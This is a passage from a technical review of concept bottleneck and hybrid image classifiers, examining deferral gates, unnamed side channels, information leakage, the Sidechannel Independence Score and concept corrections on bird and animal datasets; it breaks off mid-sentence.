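Here ε is how much worse the ordinary tree is than the best tree without deferral, δ is how far the choice of leaves is from optimal, and α is how much the black box's accuracy varies between regions of the data. If the black box is about equally accurate everywhere, α is small and planning for deferral can't help much. Even then, the limit allows a gap of 12.5 points, far more than the average difference in the experiments. The two methods that planned for deferral did better on artificial data in which the black box was good in some regions and bad in others.

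Another experiment used a decision tree to classify the bird species in CUB, with predicted concepts as its questions. A tree with at most eight questions per bird matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck that used a neural network with 60,000 parameters for its final step. The tree decided 57% of the images itself and deferred the rest to a black box that worked directly from the image. It may have deferred so often because eight yes-or-no questions can lead to at most 256 leaves, barely more than the 200 species. The tree learned from a full training set, and it can't classify new species because its leaves refer to a fixed list.

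### Several experts and a remainder

An earlier image system, which Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, call "route, interpret, repeat", splits a trained black box into several readable models and a remainder. The program first learns to predict named concepts from the black box's internal features. It then repeats three steps:

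1. A selector network reads the concept values of an image and sends the image either to a new interpretable expert or onwards. Developers set the minimum share that the expert must cover.
2. The expert learns to reproduce the black box's output on its images, using logical rules over the concepts.
3. A new black box learns the difference between the old black box and the expert, with a focus on the images that no expert has covered yet. It is the starting point for the next round.

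The process stops once the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the remaining black box falls below 70% accuracy. Different experts can use different concepts for the same species. For the bay-breasted warbler, one relied on grey legs, another on a solid belly pattern and a third on a multicoloured back.

| Dataset and network | Original black box | Experts only (share of images covered) | Experts and remaining black box |
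|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-101 | 88% | 86% (90%) | 84% |
| CUB, vision transformer | 92% | 91% (95%) | 90% |
| AWA, ResNet-101 | 89% | 87% (91%) | 86% |
| AWA, vision transformer | 99% | 97% (94%) | 94% |

The experts decided over 90% of images in most cases and were nearly as accurate as the original black box. The fallback was much less successful. With the remaining black box included, the system was 2 to 5 points less accurate than the original black box on its own. If the 86% for CUB refers to the images that the experts covered, the remaining black box got only about two thirds of the others right:

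(0.84 − 0.90 · 0.86) / 0.10 = 0.66

Rounding in the published figures could shift this by about ten points. Ghosh and colleagues found that the original black box also did badly on these leftover images. The selectors had therefore left over images that were hard for every model, and falling back to the black box on such images gains little.

Their selectors are neural networks, so a person can see the concept values that go in but not why an image went to a particular expert. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) omits the black-box answer. A selector picks one of M readable formulas for each image, and every formula uses only concepts. As in the concept memory reasoner, unnamed features can still influence the class through this choice. The influence is limited because a choice among four formulas can convey at most two bits of information.

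### Unknown attributes for few-shot episodes

Zarei and Komeili's attribute classifier has a fallback for N-way K-shot episodes, which adds "unknown attributes", or learned features without names. A network with the same structure as the attribute predictor computes them from the image. There are as many unknown attributes as named ones, so 312 for birds. The network learns them by classifying episodes from the base classes, as a prototypical network does.

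Left to itself, this network might simply relearn "white eye" or "black forehead". If a person then corrected the named attribute, the unknown ones would still contain the old value. The training objective therefore includes a penalty:

L = L_cls + λ · I(ā, â)

L_cls is the classification loss, and λ is 2. I(ā, â) is the mutual information between the unknown attributes ā and the named ones â, which is zero if neither list helps to predict the other. Nobody can compute it directly for lists this long, so a small auxiliary network f_I estimates it from below:

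I(ā, â) ≥ E[f_I(ā, â)] − log E′[exp f_I(ā, â)]

The first average, E, uses pairs in which both lists come from the same image. The second, E′, uses pairs that combine the unknown attributes of one image with the named attributes of another. The auxiliary network learns to give higher scores to the matching pairs, which is possible only if the two lists have something in common. The main network then changes the unknown attributes to make matching harder. The auxiliary network gets ten updates for each update of the main one.

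The penalty can't remove all overlap if both lists are to be useful. If each list could identify all 100 base species by itself, the two would share at least the identity of the species, which is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, when all species are equally common. So the penalty works against the classification loss. The estimate of the overlap is also a lower limit, so a value near zero may only mean that the auxiliary network, with two hidden layers of 50 units, failed to detect the overlap.

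### One switch for the whole episode

After training both kinds of attributes, Zarei and Komeili freeze those networks and train the gate. It has nearly the same structure as the network that selects named attributes. It reads the five class prototypes in sequence, each consisting of the selected named attributes and all the unknown ones, and outputs a single number u. With squared Euclidean distance, the distance between a query and class k is

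Σⱼ sⱼ · (âⱼ − Aₖⱼ)² + u · Σⱼ (āⱼ − Uₖⱼ)²

Here sⱼ is 1 if the selector kept named attribute j and 0 otherwise, and Aₖ and Uₖ are the named and unknown parts of the prototype. If u is 0, only named attributes count. If u is 1, the unknown attributes join them. The gate's training objective is

L_gate = L_cls + β · u

so it should switch on the unknown attributes only if they reduce the classification loss by more than β.

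Switched episodes use named and unknown attributes together, whereas Wang's model sends deferred cases to the black box alone. The unknown attributes act as a side channel. In the main 1-shot experiments on birds, the selector kept about 97 named attributes, so the 312 unknown ones would outnumber them about three to one. A program can still calculate how much of the margin between two species came from each group, but it can't turn the unknown group's share into reasons. Zarei and Komeili argue that heatmaps keep the whole system interpretable, but a heatmap would show only where an unknown attribute responds.

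The gate chooses before it receives any queries. In a bird episode, either all 80 queries get the unknown attributes or none do, even if the named attributes would have been enough for most of them. One advantage is that the gate can't favour a particular answer for a particular photograph.

### How much accuracy the fallback recovers

Zarei and Komeili trained the gate with two values of β for each dataset. They also repeated the experiment with a random tenth of the named attributes, to see what happens when the list is clearly inadequate. All results are for 5-way 1-shot episodes, with transparency in brackets:

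| Named attributes | Named only | Gate, fewer episodes switched | Gate, more episodes switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, all | 56.3% (100%) | 57.5% (84%) | 60.5% (50.3%) |
| CUB, one tenth | 48.1% (100%) | 52.0% (74.8%) | 58.6% (28.3%) |
| AWA, all | 42.6% (100%) | 43.1% (89.3%) | 45.2% (48%) |
| AWA, one tenth | 36.3% (100%) | 38.3% (69.3%) | 40.8% (35.5%) |

With about half of the episodes switched, the classifier reached 60.5% on birds and 45.2% on animals, compared with 60.3% and 45.1% for the best of the four black-box methods. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, so they don't support Zarei and Komeili's claim that the classifier outperformed the black boxes. The fallback closed the accuracy gap, but in about half of the episodes the decisions no longer relied only on named attributes.

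The fallback mattered most when named attributes were scarce. With a tenth of the bird attributes, it raised accuracy by 10.5 points, to 58.6%, but named attributes alone decided only 28.3% of the episodes, and the rest depended partly on unnamed features.

In a separate experiment on human corrections, Zarei and Komeili left the unknown attributes on in every episode. Before any corrections, accuracy was 63.9% on CUB and 46.4% on AWA, higher than any of the four black boxes achieved. A prototypical network, which learns its features in much the same way as the unknown attributes, reached only 53.8% on CUB. This suggests that named and unknown attributes work better together than either does alone. Some of the gain may come from combining two networks, since the ensemble of prototypical networks that Cao and colleagues tested also beat a single one.

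β gives only rough control over transparency. On AWA, raising β from 0.03 to 0.04 increased transparency from 48% to 89.3%. With a tenth of the bird attributes, changing β by 0.05 shifted transparency by more than 46 percentage points. Setting a minimum transparency, as Ferry and colleagues do, would be easier, although a threshold chosen on base classes might still give a different transparency on novel ones.

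### Does the gate beat random switching?

Adding the unknown attributes improves average accuracy, so switching them on in randomly chosen episodes would help too. To be worth having, a gate must choose episodes in which they help more than usual. Zarei and Komeili don't report this comparison, but their averages are enough to estimate it. If T is the transparency, random switching should on average give

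T · accuracy with named attributes only + (1 − T) · accuracy with unknown attributes always on

For birds at 50.3% transparency, this is 0.503 · 56.3 + 0.497 · 63.9 = 60.1%. The random-switching figures below come from this arithmetic, not from an experiment:

| Dataset and transparency | Trained gate | Random switching, calculated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 84% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.0 |
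| CUB, 50.3% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 0.4 |
| AWA, 89.3% | 43.1% | 43.0% | 0.1 |
| AWA, 48% | 45.2% | 44.6% | 0.6 |

The trained gate's advantage is at most about 0.6 points, which is within the usual confidence intervals, so the gate may be no better than chance. The always-on figures also come from a different table than the gate's results and may be based on different episodes. Running both kinds of switching on the same episodes would measure the difference much more precisely.

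The size of the advantage depends on how well the gate picks its episodes:

advantage = (1 − T) · (average gain in switched episodes − average gain in all episodes)

On birds, the unknown attributes add 7.6 points on average. The gate's advantage of 0.4 points over random switching at 50.3% transparency means they added about 8.5 points in the switched episodes and would have added about 6.8 in the others. If the gain were normally distributed across episodes with a standard deviation of 5 points, a perfect gate that switched half of the episodes would beat random switching by 2 points.

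The same results allow another check that doesn't need the always-on figures and so also covers the experiments with fewer attributes. A good gate should switch the most promising episodes first. As β falls and more episodes switch, the gain per additional episode should therefore shrink. Dividing each increase in accuracy by the share of episodes behind it gives these gains, in percentage points per switched episode:

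| Named attributes | First episodes switched | Additional episodes switched |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, all | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| CUB, one tenth | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| AWA, all | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| AWA, one tenth | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The gain shrank in only one of the four rows. The numbers are rough because each value of β requires a separately trained gate and the first group of episodes is often small. They also provide no evidence that the gate finds the episodes that need help most. Accuracy does improve, but the unknown attributes themselves can account for nearly all of the improvement.

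### What a useful gate would need

A fallback helps only if the named attributes give a wrong answer and the combined attributes a right one. Consider an invented bird episode whose totals match the average accuracies on CUB:

| | Right with unknown attributes added | Wrong with unknown attributes added |
|---|---|---|
| Right with named attributes only | 39 queries | 6 queries |
| Wrong with named attributes only | 12 queries | 23 queries |

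Named attributes alone classify 45 of the 80 queries correctly, and adding the unknown attributes raises this to 51. A gate that switches whole episodes can only produce one of these two results. A gate that switches individual queries could get 57 right (71%) if it could identify the 12 that benefit from the unknown attributes, and the other 85% of decisions would still use named attributes alone. This would be more accurate than either whole-episode option and more transparent than adding the unknown attributes to every query.

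Uncertainty about the concepts is not enough to identify the queries where the fallback would help. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) measures how far an image's predicted concepts are from a learned list of concepts for each class. A large distance to every class means that the image fits none of the lists well. In the bird example, even a perfect detector of wrong answers would flag 35 queries, and the fallback wouldn't help with 23 of them. Accuracy would still be 71%, but transparency would fall from 85% to 56%. The selectors of Ghosh and colleagues seem to have had this problem when they sent the black box images that it also got wrong.

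A gate also has to estimate whether the fallback will be right. In few-shot recognition, it has to learn this from base classes, so it is likely to overestimate the fallback's accuracy on new species. The unknown attributes were trained to separate the base classes, so they probably help more on those classes than on new ones. Training the gate on classes that were left out when the unknown attributes were learned would give a more realistic estimate.

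A simple alternative to a learned gate is to switch to the black box when the two closest classes are almost equally far from the query in named attributes. A person could understand this rule and check it for each photograph. It would ignore the quality of the fallback, but developers could set the threshold on validation classes, where they can measure whether switching helps. A learned gate should at least outperform this rule to justify its complexity.

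Zarei and Komeili's gate is itself a black box. For birds, it takes in up to 624 numbers for each of five species, half of them unnamed, and uses them to set one switch. When a decision is based only on named attributes, a person can't find out why the gate didn't fall back. In the models of Wang and of Schwartz and colleagues, the rules or the tree determine when to fall back, so people can see the reason for the switch even when they can't see how the black box reached its answer.

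Transparency also doesn't measure which decisions keep their explanations. At 84% transparency, a good gate would send the black box the 16% of episodes in which named attributes fail most often. A better gate would concentrate the unexplained decisions in difficult episodes, where a person has the most reason to check them.

Some recent systems fall back to a person instead of a black box. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies learning to defer, which trains a model to leave some predictions to a human expert. *DeCoDe* (2025) has a selector that uses the concepts to choose whether the model decides alone, hands the case to a person or combines its prediction with the person's. These systems have to estimate when the person is likely to be right. The person would have to be a specialist to tell apart two similar lichens or sparrows.

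## How can one tell whether the named concepts still drive the decision?

Transparency is the share of cases that a system decides through its named concepts alone. This measure depends on the assumption that a value labelled "brown wings" contains only information about wings. If the value also contains other information that helps identify the species, researchers call that information leakage. In a hybrid, the side channel may also determine decisions that the explanation attributes to the concepts. Leakage and reliance on a side channel need different tests.

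### How a wing colour can give away the species

Suppose two species of sparrow both have brown wings, so the correct value of "brown wings" is 1 for both. If the concept predictor outputs 0.97 for the first species and 0.83 for the second, a rule with a threshold of 0.90 can separate them. The explanation mentions brown wings, and the bird does have them, but wing colour can't be the reason for choosing one species over the other.

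Joint training rewards a network for encoding the species in small differences between concept values. Predicting 0.83 instead of 0.97 for the second species raises its concept loss by only 0.16 (−ln 0.83 is 0.19 and −ln 0.97 is 0.03). If nothing else separates the two species, the class loss without this difference in the wing value is ln 2, or 0.69. With it, the class loss can fall almost to zero. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same effect with cats and dogs. Both have fur and a tail, but a network can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs.

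A prototype classifier can use such differences without learning a rule, because its prototypes are averages of predicted values. One attribute that differs by 0.14 adds only 0.02 to the margin between two species. If all 312 bird attributes differed by that much, the classifier's margin would be 6.1 and its confidence would be 99.8%.

### Experiments that exposed leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They first trained the concept predictor without information about the task, then trained a second network on the predictor's two scores. The second network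 was right 69% of the time, although the true concept values would have allowed only 50%.

A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so two images that are both clearly not a 4 can still have different scores. In this experiment, the "is a 4" score roughly preserved the order of the images along their main direction of variation (a correlation of −0.72), and that direction alone was enough to classify 86% of digits correctly as odd or even.

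Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. Each divided the images by a random plane through the space of pixel values, so that images on one side counted as "yes". The digits were 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again odd or even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
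| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Accuracy rose with the number of concepts, much as it does with random word strings in CLIP. Yes-or-no values carried less information than scores, but a hundred of them still carried a good deal. Rounding scores to yes or no therefore reduces leakage but does not rule it out.

A third experiment left out a concept that the task needed. Each example had three independent numbers, and the task was to decide whether at least two were positive. A classifier that knows the signs of only two numbers can be right 75% of the time, because the two signs agree in half of the cases and it has to guess in the rest. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a bottleneck with just these two concepts jointly with the classifier, and the resulting model was right more than 90% of the time. Each of the two concept values also partly revealed the sign of the third number. Given one example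 where that number was positive and one where it was negative, ranking them by either value was correct about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adding an unnamed value to the bottleneck to absorb the missing concept didn't keep that concept out of the named values. The unnamed value didn't consistently match the missing concept from one training run to the next, and the named values still ranked the third sign correctly 68 to 69% of the time. Leakage can therefore persist even when the model has a side channel.

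### How much information leaks?

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted values ĉ add about the class y for someone who already knows the true concept values c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the class. In the two-sparrow example, the true wing colour leaves one bit of uncertainty and the predicted score leaves none, so one bit leaks. To estimate leakage, one can train one classifier on the true concept values and another on the true and predicted values together, then compare their average losses, −log p(correct class), on held-out images.

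Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control how much information leaked. The estimates generally fell as the leakage was reduced. However, some estimates were negative, which the true quantity cannot be, and the results also depended on the type of classifier. Their smallest datasets had 500 examples, while a few-shot episode has only 5 to 25 labelled support images, far too few to train two reliable classifiers. The queries would also need true attribute labels.

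A simpler check is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 and measure how far accuracy falls. For Zarei and Komeili's attribute classifier, the cut-off would have to be about 0.90 rather than 0.5, because the weighted training loss inflates the values. A fall in accuracy would not prove leakage, since rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about attributes that are hard to see.

### Running a hybrid without its side channel

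A leakage measure covers information inside the concept values, while Debot and Marra measure reliance on the unnamed channel beside them. They distinguish interpretable inputs from an interpretable rule and use two extreme cases to show why one doesn't guarantee the other. In the first, a single unnamed number encodes the class and a linear rule uses only that number, so anyone can follow the rule but its input has no meaning. In the second, the unnamed number is constant and a neural network computes the class from the concepts, so all the useful inputs have names but nobody can follow the rule.

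To test the inputs, they run the same model in two modes. In normal mode, the network computes the channel value z from the image. In bottleneck mode, z no longer depends on the image, so a fixed distribution p(z) replaces p(z | x):p̄(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z) · p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. The distribution p(z) can come from averaging over the training images, or the model can learn it. In bottleneck mode, any difference between the predictions for two images must come from their concept values.

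The Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS, is the share of images for which both modes predict the same class:

SIS = (number of images with the same prediction in both modes) / (number of images)

A score of 100% means that removing the channel never changes the answer. Users can compute the score on new photographs without class labels.

Accuracy figures put a ceiling on the score. Whenever one mode is right and the other wrong, their predictions must differ, so

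SIS ≤ 1 − |accuracy in normal mode − accuracy in bottleneck mode|

In the post-hoc hybrid of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the residual raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52% to 68%, so removing it would change at least 16% of the predictions.

The SIS can be high even when the channel has a strong effect. In the robin example, a residual of +3.0 raises the probability of "robin" from 62% to 97%. The answer is "robin" in both modes, so the decision counts as independent of the channel under the SIS.

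The score also depends on how common each class is. If a model ignores its concepts, it always gives the same answer in bottleneck mode. With five equally common bird species, the two modes would then agree about 20% of the time. With a yes-or-no question that the model normally answers "yes" for 80% of images, they could agree 80% of the time. An SIS of 80% might therefore be a strong result for the bird species but uninformative for the yes-or-no question.

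### Penalising reliance on the channel

Debot and Marra turn the comparison into a training penalty. The model maximises

log p(correct class) + α · log p(correct concepts) − β · D(p, p̄)

where D measures how far apart the class probabilities are in the two modes. One option is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. In the robin example it is 0.35, so the penalty applies even though the answer stays the same. A larger β makes the model rely less on its channel, usually at some cost in accuracy.

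They tested five side-channel designs on two datasets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the tasks were to predict the labels "male", "young" and "attractive" from other facial attributes, which aren't sufficient to determine them. In MNIST-Addition, the task was to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts are sufficient to determine the sum. To limit leakage, they rounded every concept to 0 or 1 and didn't use the class error to train the concept predictor.

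Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS on both datasets. On MNIST-Addition, this was true even of models that combined concepts with a neural network and could have solved the task without the channel. Their training did not penalize using it. When trained with the penalty, these models were highly accurate and barely used the channel.

On MNIST-Addition, models with a linear rule were accurate only when they relied on the channel, and very inaccurate when they didn't. The penalty can remove unnecessary reliance on a channel, but it can't make a simple rule more powerful.

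On CelebA, the penalty changed a linear model's weights considerably but barely reduced its accuracy. The most accurate version reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed numbers until the penalty was added, when the largest belonged to named attributes such as "gray hair". Most of the total weight also moved from the channel to the concepts.

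Weights are only a rough guide to a channel's importance. Doubling an unnamed channel's value and halving its weight leaves every decision the same but makes the channel look half as important. The SIS doesn't change under such rescaling, so it is better evidence.

Two other training methods reduced reliance on the channel less. One switched the channel off for randomly chosen batches of training images, which raised the SIS only as long as accuracy didn't suffer. The other trained the concept part to predict the class alone and then let the channel correct it, as in the residual method of Shang and colleagues. This raised the SIS only slightly.

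The models trained without the penalty may have scored somewhat too low. For those models, Debot and Marra set the channel to its average over the training images, while models trained with the penalty learned a suitable fixed value. It may be that no real image produces that average, and a neural network can respond unpredictably to an input unlike anything in its training, which may have changed some predictions. The comparison would be fairer if the unpenalised models also learned a fixed value, with the rest of the network frozen.

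### The error bound is wider than stated

Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to say how close a measured SIS is to the true value. For n independent test images,

P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

They state that a measured score of 60% on 1,000 images has a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 62%. The inequality doesn't support this. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

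ε = √(ln 40 / (2 · 1,000)) = 0.043

so the interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of 2 points on either side would take about 4,600 images. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any true score, but the usual normal approximation also gives 3 points on either side. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, although anyone who plans a test from the published example would collect too few images.

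### What the other measures leave out

Transparency is the easiest measure to compute in a system with a gate, but it treats every use of the black-box part alike. At 50.3% transparency, Zarei and Komeili's classifier adds unnamed features in about half of the bird episodes. The named attributes alone might have given the same answer to most queries in those episodes. If T is the transparency and A is the share of unchanged answers among the other decisions, the SIS of the whole system is

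SIS = T + (1 − T) · A

With T = 50.3% and an assumed A of 80%, it would be 90%.

Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score, which compares the class information in the concepts c with the information in the concepts and the image x together:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

A score of 1 means that the image adds nothing to the concepts, and 0 means that the concepts are useless for the task. To estimate the score, Havasi and colleagues train a small network to predict the channel value from the concepts, then compare how well the model performs using the predicted value and using the value from the image. A low score suggests that the list lacks important concepts. They also see the score as a guide to how much a model relies on its channel.

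Debot and Marra disagree, because a channel can repeat information that the concepts already contain. For example, the concepts might fully determine the species while the linear rule gives them zero weight and uses only a single unnamed number computed from the image. The completeness score would be 1, since everything in that number could have come from the concepts, but the explanation would still be empty because the rule doesn't use any named concept.

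Another approach is to keep the channel separate from the concepts, as Zarei and Komeili do by penalising the mutual information between named and unknown attributes. Even with perfect separation, the channel could still supply other information about the species and outweigh the concepts. Separation can also do harm in the concept memory reasoner, where the channel selects which readable rule to apply. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, a channel with no information about them can only select a rule at random.

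Researchers often check instead whether accuracy improves when a person corrects the predicted concepts. If it does, the model must be using the concepts to some extent, but it may also rely heavily on the channel.

The table applies these measures to four imaginary classifiers. It shows how a model can do well on one measure and badly on another:

| Classifier | Completeness | Channel separate from concepts | Improves with corrected concepts | SIS |
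|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only a channel that repeats the concepts | High | No | No | Low |
| Uses the concepts and a channel with other class information | Low | Yes | Yes | Low if the channel often changes the answer |
| Has a channel that repeats the concepts but ignores it | High | No | Yes | 100% |
| Has no channel, but its concept values leak | Low | Not applicable | Often not | 100% |

The last row shows the main weakness of the SIS. Cutting off a channel doesn't affect information hidden in the concept values, so a leaky bottleneck gets a perfect score. The score is convincing only when combined with a check for leakage.

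None of these measures establishes that the concepts are correct. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) treat concept accuracy as a precondition for interpretability, because an explanation misleads people if the model detects "orange" where they see "red". They argue that concepts scored by vision-language models are often less accurate than those learned from expert labels. Their method spreads a few expert labels to similar images. It predicted concepts more accurately than methods without such labels, even when experts had labelled only 1% of the data.

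### Can a model leak and still be interpretable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage or a side channel has to give up accuracy. In the paper's account, leakage is benign if the model's internal values contain the class information that the concepts omit, and if the information about each named concept stays in a known place, where a person can change it without destroying the rest.

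Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalizes class errors made after all predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. The main example is a bird classifier that feeds 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers into one linear layer. Its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for a model that used only the 22 concepts, although the two predicted the concepts about equally well. The larger model was also more accurate on average across different numbers of corrected concepts.

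The rules were also similar. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species. Two concept-only models with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the extra training term shared only 2.0 with the concept-only model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call the concept-only model interpretable but not the hybrid, and argues that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested until someone defines interpretability.

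The SIS offers one such definition, and the hybrid would probably do worse on it. If removing the 500 unnamed numbers left the hybrid no more accurate than the concept-only model, at least 26% of its answers would change. Similar top-five weights don't rule this out, because five weights of 2 add up to 10, while 500 weights of 0.1 add up to 50.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that people also give partial explanations, and that the concept-only model makes many more mistakes without explaining its decisions any better. This is a reasonable case for using the hybrid, but it doesn't justify presenting the concepts as the whole reason for a decision. Comparing the two modes would show at least some of the decisions that also depend on something else.

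### Scoring a few-shot episode

A few-shot classifier builds new prototypes for every episode, so its reliance on the channel can vary between episodes. A single average might combine episodes in which the channel hardly matters with episodes in which it determines most predictions. Computing the SIS for each episode would show this variation, but would require some changes.

A channel for unnamed features may add a second distance, λ · d(z(x), Zₖ), between the query's unnamed features z(x) and each class's unnamed prototype Zₖ. Dropping this whole distance cuts off the channel. Replacing only z(x) with a constant does not, because the constant would still be closer to some prototypes than to others, which would favour those classes for every query. The prototypes also come from the support photographs, so unnamed features would still influence the answer. In Zarei and Komeili's classifier,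 dropping the distance means setting the switch u to 0 while keeping the same selected attributes.

Having few queries also makes the estimate imprecise. With 80 independent queries, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of 15 points on either side. Because the SIS needs no labels, a user could add unlabelled photographs of the same classes, and a total of about 740 queries would narrow the interval to 5 points on either side. Pooling queries from the usual 600 test episodes helps less than adding the same number of new photographs would, because the episodes reuse photographs.

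Published accuracies put a rough upper limit on the SIS of some few-shot hybrids. On 1-shot bird episodes, Zarei and Komeili's classifier was right 56.3% of the time with named attributes only and 63.9% with the unknown ones always on. If both figures describe the same episodes, its SIS was at most 92.4%. The true value could be much lower, because changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right in the accuracy figures. In the invented episode, the unknown attributes correct 12 of 80 queries and spoil 6. The resulting 7.5-point rise in accuracy would allow an SIS of up to 92.5%, but at least 18 answers have changed, so the SIS can't exceed 77.5%.

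Debot and Marra didn't test their score on few-shot episodes, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Computing it would take little compute, since it only requires repeating the final comparison without the unnamed features. Developers could also add the penalty while training on base-class episodes, but they would have to measure the SIS again on novel classes. If the attribute predictor is less reliable there, the named attributes may separate the classes less clearly, and the same unnamed features could change more of the answers.

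## Can people correct a decision through its concepts?

A concept bottleneck lets a person change a decision as well as read it. If the classifier predicts a black forehead but the bird's is brown, the person can overwrite that value, and the program recomputes the species from the corrected list of concepts. Researchers call this an intervention.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested interventions, or corrections to a model's predicted concepts, on knee x-rays and bird photographs. Their x-ray model predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then graded the arthritis from 0 to 3. Correcting only two concepts reduced its root-mean-square error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour settled every wing-colour attribute. Accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected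 several of these groups.

A program, rather than a radiologist or birdwatcher, made the corrections by looking up the correct values in the dataset. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes. Their attribute labels also came from a majority vote within each species, so a correction could replace what the photograph showed with what is typical of the species. Such a correction is a better clue to the species than an accurate description of the photograph would be.

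The training method also affected the results. Corrections helped most when the second step had learned from true concept values, since those are what a correction supplies. In one x-ray model, trained jointly with little weight on concept accuracy, corrections made the grades slightly worse. The model's concept values didn't match their names well, so a true value could be less like the values the second step had learned from than the wrong value it replaced.

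### Why correcting only the query can mislead

Few-shot classifiers have a similar problem, because their prototypes consist of predicted values. Suppose a query shows species A, which has white eyes, while species B doesn't. The attribute predictor often misses the white eyes of species A and mistakes a pale ring around the eye of species B for one. It gives "white eye" a value of 0.4 for the query, 0.4 for prototype A and 0.7 for prototype B. The attribute's share of the margin of A over B is then

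(0.4 − 0.7)² − (0.4 − 0.4)² = 0.09

The predictor's mistakes cancel, and the attribute counts slightly in favour of the correct species. If a person now changes the query's value to 1, which is true, the share becomes

(1 − 0.7)² − (1 − 0.4)² = −0.27

A correct statement about the bird has become evidence for the wrong species.

Zarei and Komeili avoid this by having the person compare the query with the classes in the episode and pick the one it most resembles in the chosen attribute. The program then sets the query's value for that attribute to the value in that class's prototype and leaves the other attributes unchanged. In the example, the person picks species A, so the query's value stays at 0.4 and the attribute still favours A.

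After such a correction, the attribute's share of the margin of the chosen class A over any other class B is (Aⱼ − Bⱼ)². This can't be negative, so the attribute no longer counts against A, but its share can still be smaller than before. If the query has a value of 0.9, A has 0.8 and B has 0.7, choosing A reduces the share from 0.03 to 0.01. The method also can't repair the prototypes. If the predictor gives A and B the same value for an attribute in which they really differ, moving the query to either one doesn't change the margin between them.

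### Results on birds and animals

Zarei and Komeili tested this on 600 5-way 1-shot episodes per dataset, correcting 5% or 10% of the attributes the selector kept. They ran the test both with named attributes only and with the unnamed "unknown attributes" switched on in every episode.

| Dataset and features | No corrections | 5% corrected | 10% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, named only | 56.3% | 59.0% | 60.3% |
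| CUB, named and unknown | 63.9% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| AWA, named only | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.7% |
| AWA, named and unknown | 46.4% | 47.8% | 48.9% |

With 10% corrected, the hybrid gained 2.8 points on birds and 2.5 on animals, compared with 4.0 and 4.1 for the named-only classifier. The hybrid was still more accurate on both datasets, and on birds it was more accurate before any corrections than the named-only classifier was after them. For accuracy alone, adding the unnamed features would help more than these corrections and wouldn't require a person.

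The hybrid gained less partly because it had fewer mistakes to correct. On birds, corrections fixed 9.2% of the named-only classifier's mistakes. At the same rate, the hybrid would have gained 3.3 points, so having fewer mistakes explains a little over half of the difference. On animals, it explains only about a sixth. The rest may come from the unnamed features, which a person can't correct. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel prevents clean corrections because it may contain information about the same concept. Zarei and Komeili penalized such overlap, but the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

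The gains required many judgements. If the selector kept as many attributes as in the main experiments, 10% is about ten attributes per bird photograph. An average episode has 35 misclassified queries, so a person would make about 350 judgements to get about three more right answers. The predictor gets about 23% of CUB attribute values wrong, so ten attributes picked at random would include only two or three wrong values. It might help to start with the attributes that contribute most to the margin between the two closest species, because correcting those can change the answer.

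### What the simulation assumes

As in the 2020 experiments, a program made the corrections from dataset labels. It looked for classes whose true attribute value matched the query's. If several matched, it moved the query to the average of their predicted values, whereas a person would choose one class.

On AWA, this procedure nearly reveals the correct class. AWA's labels describe whole classes, so the query's labels always match those of the correct class. Every correction therefore moved the query either to the correct class's value or to an average that included it. A person who can see only the photograph couldn't do this. The CUB results are more realistic because CUB's labels differ between photographs.

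A more serious problem is that the program corrected only queries the classifier had got wrong, so accuracy couldn't fall. Even random changes would have raised it by making some wrong answers right.

Knowing which answers are wrong is itself worth more than the corrections. Someone who learns that the predicted species is wrong can rule it out and pick one of the other four at random, which is right a quarter of the time. For the named-only bird classifier, this would add

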